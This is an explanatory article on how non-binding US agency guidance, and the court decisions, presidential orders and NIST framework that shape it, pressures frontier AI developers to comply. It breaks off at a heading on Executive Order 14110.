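# How non-binding government guidance steers frontier AI companies and their models

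## What agency guidance is, and why firms follow documents that do not bind them

Agency guidance is any document in which a government body states how it interprets the law or plans to use its discretion, without creating a legal duty. In the United States, such a document may be called an advisory, circular, bulletin, memo, enforcement manual or FAQ. Guidance is a form of soft law, which sets expectations that nobody can enforce directly and also includes standards, codes and pledges.

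Governments have relied heavily on soft law to steer the makers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. No US federal statute requires a developer to get a licence before releasing one, and since 2023 federal officials have worked mainly through frameworks, letters, purchasing memos and negotiated pledges. The main contrast is the European Union, which backed its code and guidelines with a statute. The best evidence on why companies comply with documents they could lawfully ignore comes from older fields of regulation, such as drugs, banking, health insurance and pollution control.

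### From statute to pledge

An agency can fill in the details of a statute passed by Congress with a legislative rule, a regulation that binds like the statute itself. Before the rule takes effect, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments from the public and answer them, a procedure called notice and comment. Some statutes also let an agency give a single firm a binding order without that procedure. In an is-informed letter, for example, the Commerce Department tells a company that it now needs a licence for a named export. Anthropic received one in 2026, and the department lifted the limits on two of the company's models on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

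Documents with no binding force of their own rank below these. An agency uses an interpretive rule to explain what it takes a statute or regulation to mean, and a policy statement to announce how it plans to use its discretion. For example, an agency that enforces a ban on unfair practices would write an interpretive rule to explain the word "unfair" and a policy statement to announce which unfair practices it will pursue first. An FAQ may do either in plainer words. A technical framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards institute NIST published in January 2023, describes methods for managing a risk and does not interpret law. A negotiated pledge is a company's own promise, worked out with officials.

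| Instrument | Who issues it | Rough speed | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Months to many years | Fines, court orders, sometimes prosecution |
| Legislative rule | An agency with rulemaking power | Usually a year or more | The same as under the statute |
| Binding order to one firm | An agency acting under an existing statute | Days to weeks | Penalties for breach of the order |
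| Interpretive rule | An agency, often through its lawyers | Weeks to months | A case under the underlying statute or regulation |
| Policy statement | Agency leadership | Weeks to months | Closer scrutiny, or a slower approval |
| FAQ | Usually agency staff | Days to weeks | The same as for an interpretive rule or policy statement |
| Technical framework | A standards body such as NIST | Often a year or more | Nothing directly, though customers may ask for it |
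| Negotiated pledge | Companies, after talks with officials | Weeks to months | Bad publicity, lost goodwill, possibly a deception claim |

The law is less settled for interpretive rules than for policy statements. Everyone agrees that a policy statement must leave the agency free to decide each case afresh. Some courts require the same of interpretive rules, but more decisions let an agency apply its interpretation as rigidly as a regulation, according to the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019).

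Agencies also produce far more guidance than regulation, with estimates for individual agencies of twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages. Much of this guidance begins with questions from companies. *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), given to a House committee, cites a former Securities and Exchange Commission official who once spent thirty hours a week answering calls from firms. Written guidance gives every firm the same answer. Parrillo also warned that an agency ordered to make policy only by regulation may make no policy at all and decide case by case instead, so that a firm learns the agency's view when the agency takes action against it.

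Ignoring guidance is lawful in itself. To punish a firm, the agency has to prove that the firm broke the statute or a legislative rule, and it should give a fair hearing to a firm that proposes another way of complying. Courts can annul guidance that they find binding, although they judge this mainly by its wording. Despite these protections, companies in many industries follow guidance because the consequences of not doing so would be too serious, which makes the guidance binding in practice.

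### Parrillo's interviews

Parrillo wanted to learn when and why this happens. For the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, he interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, most of them for 60 to 90 minutes. Career agency officials made up 26 per cent, people in industry 48 per cent, and people in NGOs and unions 19 per cent. Of the hundred who worked outside the agencies, 58 had previously worked in one. He started with well-connected members and contacts of the Conference, asked them who had experience with guidance, and followed their referrals, pursuing them furthest for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other six areas were workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, federal health programmes and banking. He used no fixed questionnaire because too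 little was known about the subject for him to decide in advance what to ask.

Edward Rubin, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2022, pointed out that this method cannot show how common a practice is. He still found it convincing when several people with decades of experience called something widespread. Referral chains favour people who know one another, and AI was not among the eight areas. The study's evidence is strongest on mechanisms, where people with opposed interests gave the same account. Drug-company lawyers said that firms defer to the FDA before it approves a product, and so did officials at Public Citizen, a consumer group that often attacks those firms.

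### Four pressures

Firms have the most obvious reason to follow an agency's guidance when they need its permission to sell a product. Parrillo found that this pressure grows with the value of the permission, the uncertainty of getting it, the cost of reapplying after a refusal, and the agency's freedom to delay. All four are high for new drugs. One former senior FDA official had two rules for applicants: find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue". Companies follow even draft guidance because a trial with the wrong design can waste $100 million.

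The prospect of delay can be enough to make a firm follow guidance. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a year or two of further questions would let a competitor get ahead, so they do what the certifying office says. Pulp mills push back much harder, because a mill that applies on time to renew its air permit keeps the old one while the EPA deliberates. Pesticide makers defer to the agency until it registers their product. After that, an EPA official said, they are in a strong position to tell the agency they are not interested.

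Continuous monitoring gives banks a reason to follow guidance. Examiners from several agencies visit for weeks at a time, with access to any document and any employee, and the largest banks have them on site all year. The rules are so complicated that no bank obeys all of them all the time, so each wants examiners who will treat a breach as an honest mistake. Following guidance helps to earn that trust. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that a document was only guidance. But a former consumer-finance consultant guessed that a bank might antagonise its regulator for a business line worth $100 million, though not for one worth $10 million or $20 million. Fear of retaliation can influence firms even when the agency has no intention of retaliating. Several people who knew the FDA well thought drug companies' worries about retaliation were overblown,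 but the companies still acted on them.

Firms also follow guidance partly because of who reads it inside the company. Federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 encouraged firms to build compliance programmes, prosecutors later made such programmes a condition of settlements, and some large firms hired hundreds of compliance officers. Many of these officers are not lawyers. They want to know what they have to do, and it matters little to them whether the answer comes from a regulation or a bulletin. In drug companies, the regulatory affairs staff, most of them trained in science or engineering, run the relationship with the FDA. GlaxoSmithKline's general counsel likened taking a lawyer to a scientific meeting at the agency to "bringing a gun to a knife fight". Many objections to guidance therefore never reach an official. Small firms without such staff may hire a contractor that has them. Doctors'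 practices that outsource their billing, for example, follow Medicare guidance more closely as a result.

The last factor is the cost of enforcement, which Parrillo divides into the chance that the agency detects and pursues a departure, the cost of the proceeding whoever wins, the chance of losing, and the sanction. All four vary widely by industry. Bad publicity does most harm where the alleged victims are customers or investors. In accounting-fraud cases, the loss in share value was about seven times the expected penalties and damages, while in pollution cases it roughly equalled them. Exclusion from Medicare and other federal health programmes can close a hospital, and the health department excludes three to four thousand people and firms a year. Fines on large companies are often small compared with the revenue from the product at issue.

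According to Parrillo, guidance fails where these pressures are missing, which supports the idea that they explain obedience. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, approves nothing in advance and has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit about once a century. Its fines are often $3,000 to $5,000. A former OSHA regional official said that the average manufacturer or construction company followed its guidance "not at all". David Vladeck, who once ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thought the agency's guidance was too weak to set new norms even for reputable firms. The FTC sued about twenty-five debt-settlement scammers one by one while many others carried on. The scammers gave up their schemes only when a legislative rule made cases quick to bring.

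### The decision in numbers

A simple formula gathers most of this together. Let c be the cost to a firm of following the guidance and B the value of the approval and goodwill it gains by doing so. Let p be the chance that the agency pursues a firm that departs from the guidance, L the cost of the proceeding, q the chance of losing it, and S the sanction. The firm follows the guidance when

c < B + p(L + qS).

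L stands outside the multiplication by q because the firm pays it even if it wins.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to launch an AI model, and an agency's guidance recommends three months of outside testing first. The tests and the lost sales would cost $40 million. The developer estimates a 5 per cent chance of being pursued, a cost of $20 million for a proceeding, a 30 per cent chance of losing and a sanction of $100 million. If the launch requires nothing from the government, B is zero and the right-hand side is 0.05 × (20 + 0.3 × 100), or $2.5 million. That is less than $40 million, so the developer skips the tests. For enforcement alone to change that decision, the sanction would have to exceed $2.6 billion, or the chance of being pursued would have to exceed 80 per cent.

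Now suppose the launch depends on a government licence to serve customers abroad, worth $400 million in profit, and the developer expects the tests to raise its chance of a timely licence from 75 to 90 per cent. B becomes 0.15 × 400, or $60 million, and the right-hand side becomes $62.5 million. The developer therefore runs the tests, even though no official has threatened it and its risk of a lawsuit has not changed.

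In practice, compliance staff may follow the guidance without anyone making this calculation, and a firm gives a sanction that would destroy it more weight than the sanction's expected value. q also depends on the guidance itself. A health-care lawyer told Parrillo that failure to follow guidance is a "bad fact" when prosecutors have to show criminal intent.

Frontier AI developers face the four pressures unevenly. They need no federal permission to release a model, but they do need government approval for other things, such as federal contracts and, when the Commerce Department requires them, export licences. This indirect pre-approval is probably the strongest pressure on them, given the arithmetic above. Continuous monitoring hardly exists. No examiner is stationed in an AI laboratory, although repeated testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI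 testing body within NIST, can build a similar but weaker relationship. Large developers employ compliance and policy staff, as other large companies do, and those staff presumably have similar habits. Enforcement has to rest on general law, above all consumer protection, where the FTC's experience suggests that guidance has little influence. But the leading developers, like carmakers, are few and conspicuous, so an agency that cared about a departure from its guidance would have little trouble finding it.

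### Why agencies grant few exceptions

This pressure would matter less if agencies readily excused firms that had a good reason to do something else. Agencies are allowed to issue guidance without notice and comment because it is meant to be flexible, but Parrillo found that they often refuse to make exceptions, and that other companies are one of the main reasons. Adam Kushner, a former director of civil enforcement at the EPA, used to tell firms that they might think its penalty policy arbitrary, but that it offered "equal arbitrariness" to everyone. If he had given one firm better terms, those that had already settled would have felt cheated, and firms in general would have been slower to report their own violations. Environmental groups, journalists and members of Congress also tend to suspect that any exception is a favour, and each exception brings requests for more. At the agency that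 runs Medicare, career staff came to see refusing everyone as fair.

Even an official who is willing to accept an alternative to the guidance has to find time to consider it. The agency must check the firm's evidence that the alternative works, and often a senior official who knows little of the detail has to approve it. The Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year whether a piece of land falls under the Clean Water Act, so its field staff work from a checklist. Firms also hesitate to go over a reviewer's head because they fear it will damage their relationship with the reviewer, and superiors have their own reasons to back their subordinates. Some officials refuse alternatives simply because they are sure the guidance is right. Parrillo considers this the least defensible reason, since an agency that wants to rule out alternatives on the merits should write a legislative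 rule.

His remedy, "principled flexibility", is based on how courts treat precedent. Whenever an agency departs from its guidance, it writes down why, makes the explanation available to its staff and the public, and applies the same exception to similar cases later. Competitors can claim the same treatment, and officials can use the stated reasons to turn down the next request if the facts differ. He admits that no agency can do this for everything, because reasons take time to check and write. He would start with the guidance that firms have the least choice about following, especially where few outsiders have a legitimate interest in uniformity or where officials cling to the document because they agree with it.

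### Structure or bad faith

The American debate over guidance has largely been about whether agencies intend to coerce firms. In an influential 1992 article, Robert Anthony argued that agencies often meant to coerce firms with documents they pretended were optional, and later critics called such documents "underground regulations". Parrillo agrees that guidance often coerces firms but disputes that agencies intend it to. The approvals, inspections and penalties that pressure firms to comply come mostly from Congress, so officials who issue guidance within that system will get obedience whatever they intend. If knowing this were enough to show bad faith, many agencies, perhaps most, could not issue any guidance in good faith.

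That argument is persuasive about the ordinary case, but it does not clear every official, and the interviews include a possible exception. After the FDA issued a rule on drug labelling in 2006, its career staff quickly added about twenty guidance documents, which many people saw as a way around the rule that the White House budget office had approved. William Funk, another administrative-law scholar, had already raised the concern that officials will choose guidance because it is easier to issue than a regulation and changes behaviour nearly as much. Parrillo replies that this complaint is about how important a policy is, not whether it binds, and that courts stopped using importance as the test decades ago. His reply is fair as legal doctrine, but it may not reassure a company that has just reorganised its business to follow an FAQ.

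Parrillo's *A Concluding Post on Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* brought together responses from fourteen scholars, who did not all agree. Kristin Hickman liked principled flexibility but doubted that agencies would always adopt it unprompted, and wanted courts to review guidance more readily. Sean Griffith argued that compliance officers, whose loyalties are divided between shareholders and regulators, may never tell their firms that an exception is available. Peter Strauss put consistency first, a view that makes the binding effect of guidance seem much less of a fault. Ming Hsu Chen objected that firms also cooperate out of shared values, and Parrillo agreed, explaining that he had focused on the motives people usually have in mind when they complain of coercion.

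The sharpest practical disagreement was over procedure. Jamie Conrad, a practitioner and one of the 135 interviewees, had no strong objection to the findings. In *The Solution to Regulatory Ossification May Be Regulatory Cartilage*, Conrad proposed requiring notice and comment on drafts of sufficiently momentous guidance, though the threshold would be hard to define. Stuart Shapiro warned that if guidance became harder to issue, agencies might write more regulations, but they might just as easily turn to methods even less visible to the public, such as deciding case by case or releasing information selectively.

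## How US courts and presidents have policed guidance

The exemption Conrad wanted to narrow comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The act defines "rule" to cover almost any general statement an agency makes about law or policy, but its notice-and-comment procedure "does not apply" to interpretive rules or general statements of policy.

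Congress did not define "interpretive rule", so courts have had to decide which documents qualify. Most of the cases come from companies or states that believed an agency had given them a binding order and called it guidance. A judge must first decide whether the court may hear the case, and then whether the document is really a legislative rule issued without the required procedure.

### Changing an interpretation

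The leading case on the exemption, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), was about overtime pay for mortgage-loan officers. The Labor Department wrote in 1999 and 2001 that these officers were entitled to it. After new regulations in 2004, the bankers' trade association asked again, and the department replied in a 2006 letter that the officers were not entitled to overtime. In 2010 the department reversed itself again and withdrew the letter. It never asked for public comments on any of these opinions.

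The bankers relied on a doctrine of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies. Since 1997 that court had required notice and comment whenever an agency significantly changed a settled interpretation of its own regulation, reasoning that the change in effect amended the regulation. All nine justices rejected the doctrine. The APA requires an agency to use the same procedure to change a rule as it used to issue it, so an agency that can issue an interpretation without notice and comment can change it the same way. The majority added that courts may not impose procedures that Congress left out.

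The bankers had waited too long to argue that the 2010 document was really a legislative rule, so the Court did not say how to tell such a rule from an interpretation. It pointed to other protections. Courts can strike down an arbitrary change, and Congress can write a safe harbor, which protects a firm from liability if it follows a named standard. Overtime law has one for employers who relied on an earlier interpretation. Without a safe harbor, a new administration can replace its predecessor's reading in a day, and a company that reorganised itself around the old reading has no right to be heard first.

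### When guidance amounts to a rule

Fifteen years before *Perez*, power companies and trade associations for the chemical and petroleum industries brought the boundary question to the D.C. Circuit in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). The Clean Air Act requires large polluters to hold operating permits, which state and local authorities issue and the EPA can block. Under a 1992 regulation, a permit had to include "periodic monitoring" if the emission standard for the plant required no regular testing. In a nineteen-page guidance document posted online in September 1998, the EPA instructed the authorities to check whether the testing in existing standards was good enough and to add more where it was not.

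The EPA argued that nobody could challenge the document because it was not binding. The judges agreed it lacked the formal force of law but looked at how the agency used it. They wrote that guidance is binding for practical purposes if an agency treats it like a legislative rule, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe their permits will be invalid unless they comply. The EPA conceded that its position was settled, and its field staff had to apply it. State officials were already citing the document to demand continuous smoke monitors at plants where the standard called for a trained observer. The court wrote of the document, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates," and gave little weight to its last paragraph, a disclaimer that the EPA had attached to all its guidance since 1991.

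The judges then compared the guidance with the regulation, which let states add regular testing where a standard had none. The guidance let states increase existing testing, perhaps from once a year to once a month, though a single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars. In 1992 the EPA had promised to use rulemaking to fix any federal standard with inadequate monitoring. The court concluded that the agency had in effect amended its regulation without the required procedure, and it set the guidance aside. Some of the precedents it cited relied on a doctrine that the Supreme Court later overruled in *Perez*, but the rule that an agency may not add a duty to a regulation and call it an interpretation does not depend on that doctrine.

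A court can find that guidance is a legislative rule from its wording alone. In *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA guidance on PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, was a legislative rule because it was worded as binding on both the agency and applicants. The court did not need to examine how the EPA had applied it.

Flexible wording does not always protect guidance in court. In November 2014 the Department of Homeland Security announced DAPA, a programme under which millions of parents living in the country unlawfully could have obtained temporary permission to stay and applied for permission to work. The memo told staff to decide each case on its facts, and the government called it a policy statement. Texas and twenty-five other states sued. In *Texas v. United States* (2015), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for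 Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was sceptical of that label. It asked whether the memo imposed rights or obligations and whether it "genuinely" left officials free to use their discretion.

The trial judge, Andrew Hanen, had decided that the memo gave officials discretion only in name, as the immigration-law site MyAttorneyUSA explains. His main evidence was that officials had refused only about 5 per cent of 723,000 applications under an earlier programme with a similar memo. The Fifth Circuit upheld his order blocking DAPA, and the Supreme Court left it in place in 2016 by splitting four to four. Judge Carolyn King, dissenting in the Fifth Circuit, objected that Hanen had called the memo a pretext before anyone had applied it and without holding an evidentiary hearing. That is a serious weakness, because a low refusal rate may only mean that most applicants qualified. Still, the suspicion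 that staff would apply the criteria rigidly was plausible, since Parrillo found that some agencies treat guidance inflexibly.

The ruling also left agencies some room to decide when to enforce the law. The states had not challenged the government's choice of whom to deport first, and courts presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. The judges reviewed DAPA because it also made people eligible for benefits such as driving licences. By the same logic, it would be hard to sue an agency that merely announced it would not pursue AI developers who had tested their models, but easier if the agency made tested models eligible for some new legal benefit.

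### Final agency action

A challenger usually also has to show final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. In that case, Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts sued over a Fish and Wildlife Service opinion that recommended keeping more water in reservoirs to protect two species of fish. The opinion was formally advice to another agency, but the Supreme Court held that it was final action because the other agency would gain legal protection for harming the fish if it followed the opinion's conditions.

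The Court applied this test generously in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). Three companies applied for a permit to mine peat on a 530-acre tract in Minnesota. The Corps formally determined that the tract's wetlands fell under the Clean Water Act because they had a significant connection to a river some 120 miles away. The companies disagreed, but mining without a permit risked criminal and civil penalties, and the average applicant for such a permit spent 788 days and $271,596, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The Corps argued that the companies had to either mine without a permit or complete the permit process before they could go to court.

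All eight justices disagreed. If the Corps had found no protected water, its finding would have shielded the companies from government enforcement for five years. The opposite finding denied them that safe harbor, so it had legal consequences. The Court added that the companies did not have to wait for an enforcement case, and risk serious penalties, before challenging the finding in court. The Corps also argued that it was not obliged to issue these determinations, which Chief Justice John Roberts dismissed as a "count your blessings" argument. *Hawkes* helps companies most when an agency makes a formal finding about one of them, because general advice to an industry seldom has such a definite legal effect.

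### The challenger's dilemma

Under these decisions, a company that challenges an agency's guidance will probably win if it can prove that the guidance is binding, because the agency skipped notice and comment. Otherwise, it will probably lose before any judge considers whether the agency misread the law. For example, the D.C. Circuit (2017) rejected a challenge to an EPA change that made it slightly easier for projects to satisfy limits on particulate pollution. The court did not decide whether the change violated the Clean Air Act, as the challengers claimed, because the provisions on coarser particles did not bind the agency or anyone else, and the challengers could not show that those on finer particles would harm them.

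Widespread compliance makes it harder to prove in court that guidance is binding. Under *Appalachian Power* and *Texas*, the best evidence is how officials treat those who depart from the guidance, and if every company complies, there are no such cases to show a judge.

An invented example shows how much depends on wording. Suppose that, under a new statute, hospitals may use an AI model only if a federal agency certifies that its developer has tested it "adequately". The agency posts an FAQ about how much outside testing is enough. A flexible answer might read:

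> Ninety days of outside testing will usually be enough. Developers may propose a shorter or different programme, and staff will judge each proposal on its evidence.

A strict answer might read:

> Developers must complete ninety days of testing at a laboratory on the agency's list. Staff will reject any application without it. This FAQ is guidance and does not have the force of law.

The flexible answer would probably survive a court challenge. Because it obliges nobody to do anything, a court would likely dismiss the case for lack of final agency action. If the court did consider the procedure, it would probably call the answer a policy statement.

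The strict answer would probably fail. As in *General Electric*, its text binds both the staff and the applicants, and a disclaimer did not protect the EPA's guidance in *Appalachian Power*. Nobody could derive ninety days, or a list of laboratories, from the word "adequately", so the agency would struggle to argue that it was only interpreting that word. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), another federal appeals court rejected a similar argument about a memo that required eight-foot fences around dangerous animals, when the regulation required only sound construction. The court held that choosing one number from several reasonable ones required notice and comment.

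The flexible answer could still fail in court later. If developers proposed forty alternatives and staff refused all of them, a court could find that the agency did not really exercise the discretion it claimed. But a developer might never propose an alternative. If certification is worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the agency has named only ninety days of testing as usually enough, the developer will probably test for ninety days under either answer. Careful wording therefore protects the agency from lawsuits more than it frees the developer.

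### How much weight an agency's reading carries

A company can also ignore the guidance and contest the agency's reading of the statute if the agency takes it to court. Agencies used to have an advantage in such disputes. Under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. On 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to two in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (SCOTUSblog, "Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo"), because the APA requires judges to decide questions of law themselves.

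An agency's opinion can still help persuade a judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that courts may give it "weight" or "respect" under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). The weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned the interpretation is and whether the agency has held it consistently. Agencies can use the freedom that *Perez* allows to change an interpretation, but one that changes with every president is less persuasive. When Congress gives an agency discretion over a question, judges check that the agency has stayed within its authority and given good reasons, without choosing the policy themselves.

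*Loper Bright* probably changed less for guidance than for regulations. After *United States v. Mead* (2001), courts seldom applied *Chevron* to documents issued without formal procedure, so most guidance already received only *Skidmore* weight. *Loper Bright* also did not overrule the separate, narrower doctrine under which courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation.

A better chance in court may also make little difference to what a company does. The hypothetical developer that wanted nothing from the government was already going to ignore the guidance. Halving its 30 per cent chance of losing if the agency pursued it would lower the expected cost of ignoring the guidance from $2.5 million to $1.75 million. For the developer that needed an export licence, following the guidance would still be worth $60 million in expected profit.

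In June 2025, the Court extended the same independence to more enforcement cases. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over junk faxes, it held that trial judges need not accept a Federal Communications Commission interpretation merely because nobody had challenged it within the sixty days Congress allowed. A company that did not challenge an agency's order in time can therefore usually still argue, if it is later sued, that the agency misread the law.

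### Guidance letters as threats

The First Amendment offers another way to challenge guidance, one that does not depend on final agency action. It limits jawboning (informal government pressure on a private party to do what the government has not ordered by law) when officials use it to suppress speech. The main recent case began with guidance letters to banks and insurers.

In 2017 Maria Vullo, head of New York's Department of Financial Services, began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered to its members. Some of the policies illegally covered intentional crimes. In February 2018, shortly after a gunman murdered seventeen people at a school in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she told them that her department would be less interested in violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's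 stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent regulated firms letters headed "Guidance on Risk Management", encouraging them to review any relationship with the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". Lloyd's and two other companies ended their NRA programmes and paid fines of $1.3 million to $7 million.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, dismissed the NRA's lawsuit, partly because it found the tone of the letters even-handed. The Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit on 30 May 2024 in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The justices held that an official may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but may not do anything that a reasonable person would take as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. They read the letters together with Vullo's power to investigate and fine the recipients, and with the alleged offer to Lloyd's.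 A promise to overlook violations can coerce as effectively as a threat to prosecute them, according to the passages in *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by one of the NRA's lawyers. The fact that some of the insurance was illegal did not change the justices' conclusion.

The NRA ruling did not make guidance letters suspect in general. FindLaw (2024) notes that the Court did not break from precedent, and Bloomberg Government's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court's Narrow NRA Ruling* (2024) reported that regulators kept wide latitude. The NRA's allegations were unusually strong, including that an official struck a bargain in a private meeting with a company over which the official had direct power.

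Even so, the NRA won no damages from Vullo. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, a unanimous panel gave her qualified immunity, the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. This doctrine protects officials from damages unless they violated an already clearly established right. The judges stressed the "markedly attenuated link" between valid law enforcement against insurers and harm to the NRA's speech, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The NRA appealed again, but the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 23 February 2026, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

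A court can order an official to stop even if the official is immune from damages, but the plaintiff must prove continuing or future harm. This was the obstacle in *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided four weeks after *Vullo*. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials or show that this was likely to happen to them again. The majority did not decide whether the government had coerced anyone.

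The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*, written between the two decisions, anticipated the contrast. Vullo had direct authority over the insurers, and the NRA's former partners were still refusing its business. The federal officials probably had less power to punish the platforms, and the users had trouble showing that they still faced censorship. An AI company that suspected jawboning would have to overcome the same difficulties and also show that officials were targeting speech. A threat to punish it for publishing certain views would meet that last requirement, but a letter asking it to test a model for cyber risks before release might not.

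### Presidential orders

Presidents can control guidance without waiting for a lawsuit. In October 2019 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13891, which told agencies to put their guidance in searchable online databases and to write regulations on how they would issue it. Those regulations had to let the public comment on significant guidance. Thirty-two departments and agencies wrote them, according to *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The institute is a free-market think tank that strongly supports these limits.

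On 20 January 2021, his first day in office, Joe Biden revoked the order through Executive Order 13992, and agencies then rescinded their regulations. The health department argued that the requirements were burdensome and reduced its flexibility. The institute thought the reversal had more to do with politics than with reasoned judgment. But in *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance*, University of Wisconsin political scientist Yackee (2021) concluded that the original order had not achieved its aims of openness and public participation. She proposed a lighter system, with one central repository and public comments on major guidance immediately after agencies issue it. This would let agencies act quickly while still hearing objections.

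Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The same list of revocations includes Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI (Federal Register, 2025). It does not mention Executive Order 13891, so it lifted the ban on the old restrictions without expressly restoring them. Within weeks, Executive Order 14192 required agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they issued a new one, and it defined regulations to include guidance. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi reinstated a 2017 Justice Department policy against using guidance to create binding obligations.

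These controls, like the guidance they regulate, are hard to enforce in court. The January 2025 order ends with a standard clause stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A company generally cannot sue just because an agency ignored an order with that clause. It has to rely on the White House to enforce the order, and the White House may be the source of the guidance.

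### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can also cancel guidance. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, before the rule takes effect. Congress then has a limited time to overturn it by a simple majority in each house, subject to the president's veto. The law uses the APA's broad definition of a rule, so it covers much guidance that is exempt from notice and comment. It does not cover rules that apply only to a particular company, which probably excludes most letters to a single AI developer.

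Agencies often fail to submit guidance to Congress, which means Congress can still overturn it years later. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a bulletin warning car lenders about discriminatory interest rates but did not submit it. The GAO concluded in December 2017 that the bulletin was a rule. That opened the period for a vote, and Congress overturned the bulletin in May 2018.

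Because the president can veto a resolution overturning a rule, Congress mostly uses the Act when a new president wants to undo a predecessor's work. By the Competitive Enterprise Institute's count, Congress had used it to overturn twenty rules by the end of 2022, sixteen of them in 2017 and 2018. A new president's appointees can usually withdraw guidance without a vote. But a resolution also bars the agency from reissuing the document in substantially the same form, and a later administration cannot lift that ban without a new statute.

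## 2023 and 2024: the first US frameworks and company pledges

NIST wrote most of the early federal guidance for AI developers. It cannot license, inspect or fine an AI company, so a developer that disliked its advice could ignore it without going to court. Between 2023 and early 2025 the government added a reporting order, negotiated pledges and two testing agreements. Only the reporting order placed a legal duty on developers.

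### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress asked for the AI RMF in a 2020 statute, and NIST spent eighteen months developing it. More than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments on the drafts, according to Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*, and by the day the framework came out, some had promised to use or promote it.

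NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides managing AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists 72 outcomes under them. Governing means writing policies, deciding who is responsible for which risks and holding executives accountable for the decisions. Mapping means working out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Measuring means testing the system, with help from people who did not build it. Managing means acting on the results, which includes deciding whether to go ahead and keeping a way to switch the system off.

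Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes software. The developer names the executive who will approve the release and sets a limit on how much risk it will accept. Its staff then list the ways the model could do harm, including by helping criminals break into computers. Outside experts try the model on a hundred test programs, and it breaks into twenty of them. The developer would hold the model back or add safeguards if its limit were ten, but release it if the limit were thirty.

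Developers that accept different levels of risk could each say they had followed the AI Risk Management Framework, because NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. NIST also says that the suggested actions are not a checklist, and firms may pick the categories that suit them. This flexibility let NIST write one document for banks, hospitals and AI laboratories, but it also makes the framework hard to violate. NIST left it to later work to evaluate whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

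Early signs of the AI RMF's effect on companies were poor. In January 2024, *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) described private firms' use of the practices it recommends as "sporadic and selective at best" and warned that this use could give harmful practices an appearance of legitimacy. A later simulation suggests one reason for the weak adoption. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) used a language model to play four employees of a lender, from a senior executive to the owner of an AI system, applying the AI RMF to difficult cases. A language model also scored the 120 answers. The simulated employees could generally turn the framework into tasks for their own jobs, but those tasks did not always reach anyone with the authority to change the system. The framework also suited a conventional credit-scoring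 model better than an AI assistant for loan officers, where much of the risk came from how people relied on it. No real lender took part, so the simulation offers a plausible explanation for weak adoption but does not measure it.

### Executive Order 14110

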